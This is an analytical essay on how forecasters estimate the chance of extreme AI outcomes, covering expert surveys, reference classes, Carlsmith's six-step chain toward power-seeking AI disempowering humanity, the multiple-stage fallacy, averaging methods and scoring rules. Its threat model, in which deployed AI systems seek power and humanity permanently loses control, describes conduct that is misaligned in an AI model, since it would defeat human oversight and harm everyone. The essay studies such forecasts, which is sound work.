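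The Harvard audience gave the highest figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between them and the AI researchers partly to self-selection, since the audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys. The 50.5% is the average from before the event, so the speakers had not yet influenced it.

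Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a similar sample, which it describes as junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10%.

Other polls ask people to choose one outcome instead of giving probabilities, and their results are easy to misread. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews, in which 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run. That figure is a share of people, not a probability like the 9% from 2023. A researcher who gives extinction a 30% chance and a good outcome 60% would choose "good", and the results would not show the 30%.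 Something like this may have happened in the Cybernews poll, where nearly half of the respondents expected a good effect overall, yet 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

### Forecasters with a track record

AI researchers know the technology, but few have shown skill at forecasting. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought experts together with superforecasters. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

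Both figures are far below those of the safety leaders, partly because extinction is a narrower event, and some safety leaders saw more danger in disempowerment without extinction. Question format can also change answers about very small probabilities. But differences in definition cannot explain why two groups answering the same question differed by a factor of eight. Individual forecasts varied far more. With seven answers of exactly zero excluded, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

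The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more recent forecasts, though not of extinction. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists predicted how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities for the top three levels, which leave about a third for the lower levels combined.

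| Level by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The scale measures the size of the effect, not whether it is good or bad. Human extinction and the grandest versions of Heaven would presumably both be at level 10. If so, the average expert gave these outcomes a combined probability of no more than 11% by 2040, and some of that must cover changes that are as large as the rise of humans but neither wonderful nor terrible. A more modest Heaven might fit at level 9, but so would many Intermediate outcomes, since agriculture itself brought both more food and new diseases. Experts gave the highest probability to the level of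 electricity, the favourite comparison of those who expect AI to be a normal technology.

A low probability for level 10 by 2040 does not imply a low probability later in the century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, although a product of medians is only approximate. Most of the panel's probability for very capable AI therefore falls after 2040.

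The panel's expectations are also rising. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The level that the largest share of superforecasters considered most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. The superforecasters' views on how much AI will matter are now close to the experts', but this does not show that the two groups have moved closer on extinction.

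In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Respondents again had to choose an overall verdict, so these shares don't measure how much probability anyone gave to extreme outcomes.

### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

For the panel's most widely discussed result, panellists read descriptions of AI capabilities in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. Under slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but rarely solves hard problems in a new way. Under rapid progress, it writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer by itself.

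The institute asked its expert panel to predict what percentage of panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average predictions were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When the institute announced the panel in 2025, *Introducing LEAP* incorrectly presented these figures as the average expert's probabilities for the two scenarios.

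Bouchard compared this with an election. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% chance of winning. Similarly, two panellists could both answer 23% for rapid progress but hold different beliefs. One might be certain that opinions in 2030 will be divided, with 23% of the panel choosing rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow, and so be sure that most of the panel will not choose rapid. The other might be certain that the panel will be unanimous and think there is a 23% chance that it will choose rapid. An expected share of votes equals the probability of a scenario only in special cases, such as when the panel is certain to be unanimous.

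By December 2025 the institute had corrected the wording. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. A co-author had defended the original presentation in a reply to Bouchard, arguing that the figure could still be read as the probability that reality best matches a scenario. The co-author also explained that the institute asked about votes because each scenario combines many separate predictions, and no measurement in 2030 will show which description fits best. A panel vote provides a definite result, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts.

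Bouchard also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It includes household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher, and panellists could not choose a future in which AI stagnates. A high starting point might lead them to expect more progress. The author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Measuring how much the descriptions influenced the answers would require a second version of the question with a lower starting point.

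We can learn almost nothing about Heaven or Hell from the corrected figures. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and panellists had to ignore whether anyone would use it. The "rapid" scenario also covers any progress faster than it describes, so it includes both a superintelligence that ends poverty and one that kills everyone. Capabilities do affect the danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that panellists considered a global AI catastrophe roughly five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow. But the author who replied to Bouchard wrote that the 2030 question "was not designed to capture the extreme possibilities", and would not personally use it to judge them. They recommended the Technological Richter Scale for the full range of possibilities, although that scale gives a paradise and an extinction the same score.

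## How is a probability for an extreme outcome worked out?

Someone who answers a survey can put the chance of extinction at 5% without explaining the figure. Forecasters who explain their estimates usually start from how often similar things have happened, multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to the outcome, or split the future into scenarios. If several forecasters disagree, someone has to combine their answers. Each method involves choices that can make the result several times higher or lower.

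### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. The base rate is how often an event happened in those cases, and it serves as a starting estimate. Human extinction has never happened, so its base rate is zero, but zero would be an absurd estimate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple way to estimate the chance of such an event, called the rule of succession. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the rule gives the chance that it happens next time as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

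The table uses this rule for every class except the first, where the estimate is one extinction per million years. The count of 20 technology scares is only an illustration, because people would disagree about which to include.

| Reference class | Record | Starting estimate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | A typical species lasts roughly a million years | 0.01% a century |
| Humanity's own past | No extinction in about 3,000 centuries | 0.03% a century |
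| Economic revolutions | No extinction in two cases, farming and industry | 25% for the next one |
| Technology scares | No extinction in 20 cases | 4.5% for the next one |

If AI brings the next economic revolution this century, these estimates of the century's risk range from 0.01% to 25%. The 25% mostly reflects ignorance, since the rule gives 50% when there are no past cases. The 0.01% comes from many more cases, but they are less relevant, because species die out when they lose their habitat or meet a new competitor, and none has built a machine more intelligent than itself.

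Some researchers prefer the narrower class of species whose fate came to depend on a more intelligent one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) discusses chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on humans. He finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

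The record of technology scares also depends on how people responded to them. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. If fear prevented some disasters, the record is a poor guide to what happens when people ignore the danger.

Two people can also choose different reference classes for the same question. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expects people to waste any warning they get from an AI disaster. His precedent is COVID-19, which cost about $10 trillion, yet he did not expect it to end even the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that changed the nuclear industry.

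Another reason past survival is weak evidence is that only survivors can consult the record. Suppose that 1,000 planets like Earth each invent ten dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 904 planets survive. If the chance is 50%, only about one does. Historians on every surviving planet find that no technology has ever wiped out their civilisation. They would find this whatever the risk had been, so they can't simply infer the risk from their own history.

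Philosophers disagree about how far to discount such a record. Some take it as given that someone is there to ask the question, and conclude that survivors learn nothing about the risk from having survived. Others reason that historians are much more likely to exist if technologies are usually safe, so survival is still good evidence of safety. Accidents and smaller catastrophes can be more informative than the absence of extinction, because the problem is much smaller when plenty of people are left to record what happened. Humanity's 3,000 centuries also passed without advanced AI, so at best they show that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are rare.

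### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith's own estimate relies mainly on a second method. He considers one route to existential catastrophe by 2070, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. He divides this route into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
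| 1. People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
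| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Out of 100 imagined futures, 65 pass the first step, 52 of those also pass the second, and about five pass all six. Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He gave step 3 only 40%, partly because he expected tests to reveal many faults before release and companies to fear regulation and lawsuits. He also gave 40% to step 5, because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

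He called the result "highly-unstable". Low and high values for the steps in the chain gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would also have added a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that skip one of the steps, such as one caused by a system someone built out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

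By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that the technology will arrive (step 1) can't explain the whole increase, because setting that step to 100% raises the product to only 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step or about catastrophes outside the chain.

The main objection to this method is that a long chain of stages tends to give too low a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets then put his chance of the nomination at 75%, whereas the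 two remaining stages at 50% each would have implied 25%.

Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make with such chains. They don't account for what they would have learned by the time the earlier stages had happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid giving any stage a probability near 0% or 100%. The third mistake means anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

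An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 25% chance of being strong, and a strong candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of six stages. Otherwise the candidate is weak and has a 35% chance of passing each stage. The chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, and using 50% for every stage gives a 1.6% chance of passing all six. The true chance is 18.5%, because a strong candidate usually passes every stage. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, so the chance of passing the fifth is 92%.

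Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate suffers from the same problem. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step, each probability ends up near 50%. Six steps then give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 77% with three steps. With all six, it came to 69%, although he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

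He also points out that a chain of conditions can lead to survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and deal with it competently. Someone might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. This is a good reply, but his critics say the same kind of thing about his own six steps.

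*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* adds that it matters whether the aim is to avoid a catastrophe or to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If one of Carlsmith's steps hasn't happened by 2070, humanity will have avoided that catastrophe until then, but it may still happen later.

Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replying to Yudkowsky, who had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He accepted that it is hard to imagine having really seen the earlier steps happen, but he thought a chain still helps people notice what could go wrong. To estimate how many potential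 customers will buy something, businesses often multiply the shares who get through each stage, and he thought this works much better than guessing the total.

In defence, Carlsmith argues that some outcomes do need many things to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster who treats this as a single event can easily miss how unlikely it is. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses this opposite mistake of failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain.

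*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* addresses how lists of separate dangers can mislead in the other direction. If someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. A reader who finds every figure reasonable may accept a total that is much too high.

Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If the number of steps had determined his answer, using fewer should have raised it. The check is weak, though, because he already knew the first result and admitted that he was used to thinking in the original six steps.

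The objection is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but the chain is still useful because comparing its steps shows where people disagree, which a single figure from each would not. Soares's six-step answer is about 13 times Carlsmith's. Soares put step 3 at 90% and step 5 at 95%, while Carlsmith put both at 40%. Those two steps make Soares's answer more than five times as high, while the other four together raise it only by a factor of two and a half. They therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop a disaster once it had started.

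### Splitting the future into scenarios

Forecasters can also imagine several futures and estimate the danger in each. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked experts for the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The table gives their median forecasts for different rates of AI progress up to 2030.

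| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To turn the last row into a single probability, one multiplies each forecast by the chance of its scenario and adds the results. If, for illustration, slow progress has a 75% chance and rapid progress 25%, the total is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%. If each has a 50% chance, the total is 6%. A full calculation would also need a forecast for moderate progress and the chance of that scenario. The panel's earlier figures of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid can't be used as these chances, because they are predictions of how panellists will vote.

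This method separates how likely rapid progress is from how dangerous it would be, which a single estimate combines. Someone who believed the 4% and then learned that progress up to 2030 had been rapid would have to raise it to 10%, even if their view of how dangerous such progress is had not changed. But the answers are limited by how well forecasters can imagine the scenario, which is also the weak point of estimates built from a chain of steps.

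Even with the right weights, the 4% would be only approximate, because combining medians is as unreliable here as adding them up was in the AI Impacts surveys. An example with three imaginary experts shows how far off the result can be.

| Expert | Catastrophe if slow | Catastrophe if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Expert's own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 25% | 2.75% |
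| C | 10% | 40% | 60% | 28% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 25% | 2.75% |

Combining the first three medians gives 4%, but the median of the experts' own totals is 2.75%, and their average is about 11%. The average is so much higher because Expert C thinks rapid progress is both more likely and more dangerous than the others do. It would be better to calculate each expert's total first and then combine the totals.

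The difference between the two scenarios also reflects more than speed. Optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation, and some of the extra danger could come from those differences. Slowing AI down might therefore reduce the risk by less than the table suggests, or by more if the extra time were used well.

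The forecasts also don't measure the probability of Hell, because they include a catastrophe that kills 15% of humanity even if the survivors recover, and they leave out a takeover that kills no one. The panel considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

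### Averaging people who disagree

The arithmetic and geometric means of the same estimates can differ even when both are calculated correctly, because they measure different things. If one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 5.05%. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%.

The arithmetic mean is the right one if the experts describe two possible worlds that are equally likely to be the real one. Suppose there are 2,000 worlds, half with a risk of 10% and half with a risk of 0.1%. About 100 of the first group and one of the second suffer a catastrophe, which is 101 out of 2,000, or 5.05%. An insurer who assumed the risk was 1% would charge too little to cover its losses.

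The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are making rough guesses at the same number. Suppose the best estimate from the available evidence is 1%, and experts tend to miss it by a factor of ten in either direction. If one guesses 10% and the other 0.1%, the geometric mean is 1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, because the high guess is much further from 1% in percentage points than the low one.

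Forecasters who use the geometric mean usually apply it to odds instead of probabilities. The two experts' probabilities of avoiding catastrophe are 90% and 99.9%, with a geometric mean of 94.8%. Adding the 1% for catastrophe gives only 95.8%, but the total should be 100% because one of the two outcomes must happen. Taking the geometric mean of the odds of catastrophe, 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, avoids this problem and gives a probability of about 1.04%.

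Real forecasts differ enough for the choice of mean to matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of human extinction by 2100 at 16%, 16 times the superforecasters' estimate of 1%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 8.5%, and the geometric mean is 4%. Both means weight the two estimates equally, so someone who trusts the superforecasters' record more than Ord's arguments should give the 1% estimate more weight.

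The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows how much an estimate can depend on the type of average used. It was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk from advanced AI at 15%. The author surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumes someone builds the technology. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The author then built 5,000 artificial chains by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%.

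The essay explains the fall by the fact that low and high answers do not cancel out in a chain. A step at 10% cuts the total to a tenth, and no later step can raise it again, because even a step at 100% leaves it unchanged. Suppose, for example, that a chain has just two steps, and that half the respondents give each step 10% while the other half give each step 90%.

| First step | Second step | Product |
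|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Three of the four products are below 10%, and their geometric mean is 9%. But their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two average answers, 50% and 50%. If the answers are picked independently, uncertainty about the steps spreads out the products without lowering their arithmetic mean.

Critics of the essay made this their main objection. If the simulated chains represent worlds that people might live in, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean, which one critic put at 9.65%. The essay's other results support them. About 5% of the chains gave a risk of 50% or more, and those chains alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, which is more than the essay's 1.6%. The author defended the geometric mean as a reasonable way to combine people's forecasts, but put little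 weight on any single average.

Another problem is that mixing different people's answers can lower the average. In the two-step example, suppose that the people who give the first step 90% also give the second 90%, because they are more worried in general. Each person's two answers then multiply to either 1% or 81%, and the arithmetic mean is 41%. Random mixing adds combinations that nobody gave, with a high probability for one step and a low one for the other, and this lowers the mean to 25%. The essay's simulation may have understated the risk in the same way.

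Its method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations. If there is a 50% chance that the galaxy contains ten billion civilisations and a 50% chance that it contains only ours, the average is about five billion, yet seeing no others would be unsurprising. The average is misleading because it estimates how many civilisations exist, when the question is whether there are any besides ours. For AI, the simulated quantity is already the probability of the event in question, so its average is meaningful.

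The essay is right that the average hides important variation. About half of its simulated chains gave a risk below 3%, while a few gave a very high one. A homeowner who faces a 10% risk of fire should buy insurance, but if the risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on who did the wiring, the homeowner should first find out who did it. The essay therefore recommends more research into which kind of world people live in. It identifies whether a misbehaving AI system could go on to disempower humanity as an especially informative question. The average answer was 57% across all respondents and 76% among the 14 who called themselves experts, and this step accounts for more than half of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates.

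## Can these probabilities be checked?

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's probabilities. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain, she is well calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecast of human extinction can't be checked this way, because it concerns a single event and nobody would be left to check it if that event happened.

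Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore such forecasts. They don't object to the forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies. But they think a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, and that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction.

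### Precedent, theory and track record

Car insurers justify their estimates with past accidents among similar drivers, and a different choice of data might change the result by about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed precedents such as extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that the difference from insurance is a matter of degree, since there is never one correct reference class. But the degree matters, because the reference classes compared earlier gave anything from 0.01% to 25%.

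A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no such theory for AI. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as the human brain uses. That assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

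Extrapolation can fail even with plenty of data. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks become steadily rarer as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the trend covers only a thousandfold range of death tolls, and it has to be extended by another factor of ten million to reach extinction. The probability could be a thousand times lower if the line curves down very slightly, or much higher if terrorists get new weapons.

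Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does little to support a forecast made without precedents or a theory. In their example, someone who has called many elections correctly announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe it, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record can hide a habit of giving very unlikely events too high a probability.

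### How scoring rules treat small probabilities

Forecasting tournaments commonly use one of two scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows both as penalties, so lower is better.

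| Forecast | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.01%. A forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of 100, but the event almost never happens, so the mistake usually worsens the forecaster's score by a hundredth of a point or less.

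Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it could take to reveal such a mistake. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the exact true probability, and the other does too, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

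So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters differ slightly on only one question in a hundred, while chance affects their scores on all the others. If the lowest forecast allowed is *ε*, the expected gap between their scores is roughly *ε*² under the logarithmic rule and *ε*³ under the Brier rule. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap scales with the inverse square of the gap, which gives 1/*ε*⁴ and 1/*ε*⁶, or 10⁸ and 10¹² when *ε* is 0.01.

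However, much of that luck comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If both answered the same ones, their scores would be identical wherever the true probability was above 1%, so luck on those questions would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would affect the comparison. Simply counting how many events happen could reveal the error with even fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the estimates are probably too high, because correct estimates would produce that result only 5% of the time. The same check on estimates of 0.01% takes about 30,000 events.

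Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of small risks "simply empirically undetectable". The harder problem is the lack of precedents, because the test would need hundreds of unlikely events similar enough to an AI takeover for the result to be informative about one.

Underestimating a risk brings a much larger penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, and no later success can make up for it. Even saying 0.01% instead of 1% adds 4.6 points to the penalty if the event happens, which is about the total penalty for saying 1% for 460 events that don't happen. The Brier rule is milder because its worst penalty is 1.

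Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of the plausible range. In a footnote they say, more accurately, that the scoring rules reward the mean of the range. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, the mean is 0.37%, nearly four times the middle value. Reporting 0.37% doesn't exaggerate the chance, because the arithmetic mean is the right average when each value is equally likely to be true.

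### Predicting other forecasters

Nobody can score an extinction forecast, so some researchers have instead tried rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The theory is that the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to estimate the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of COVID-19 policies.

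The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried something similar. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports participants' estimates of the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the risk at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that those who predicted others' answers best plausibly also understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust the lower figures.

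Another explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. If most participants give low estimates, someone with a low estimate who makes this assumption will predict the group's answer correctly by accident, and someone with a high estimate will get it wrong. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about the long run. They may still have judged AI correctly. In future tournaments, anyone who wants to predict the group's answer can start from the last tournament's published medians, so forecasts could converge without any new evidence.

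### In defence of the numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and earlier at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. They call a risk "negligible" or "very unlikely", and readers interpret such words very differently. A number at least makes clear what two people disagree about.

Hickman also thinks the changes in a forecast can be more useful than its level. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The Metaculus crowd's estimate of the chance rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Like extreme AI outcomes, an invasion is a rare event without an obvious reference class.

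Numerical probabilities can also be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. In one of Hickman's examples, a sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have found this error if the sceptic had only said "extremely unlikely".

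This is a good reason to use numbers but a weaker reason to trust them. Readers could check the Ukraine forecasts within weeks and learn how much weight to give the next ones. Extinction forecasts can be consistent, clearly explained and regularly updated, and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

The same doubt applies to reassuring forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a figure of 15% and considered it optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this was about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%. They offer no better method for estimating that figure than other people have for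 estimating 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof. In their view, people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a high estimate have to defend that estimate, including against the charge that it is biased upwards. They therefore set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, which they also find less persuasive. This may be a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but neither the rule nor the lack of a reliable measurement is evidence that the risk from AI is small.

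### The same question in two formats

Researchers can at least check whether people give the same answer when the question is worded differently. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million.

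The estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. For a world population of eight billion, that is a drop from an average of 160 million deaths to fewer than 300.

Neither answer is a good measure of what people believed. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a further test. When his team removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest one remaining. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". Someone who thinks the same but has to answer in percentages might write 1% or 2%, because people rarely use percentages much smaller than that.

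The follow-up also made two changes at once, asking for odds and giving examples of rare events. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers disagreed about which change mattered more. One suggested asking for odds but giving examples of common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect would be enormous. A reduction by a factor of only 100 would lower the experts' median from 3% to 0.03%. When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters.

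Karger's team has a promising way to find out which format works better. Statisticians know roughly how many Americans die from lightning or bee stings, so researchers can ask about those risks in several formats and see which produces accurate answers. This can improve survey questions about AI, though accuracy on known risks doesn't guarantee accuracy on superintelligence.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

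Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as how well AI will do on a test or how it will affect jobs. Many of these forecasts can now be checked. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the outcomes with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

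| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
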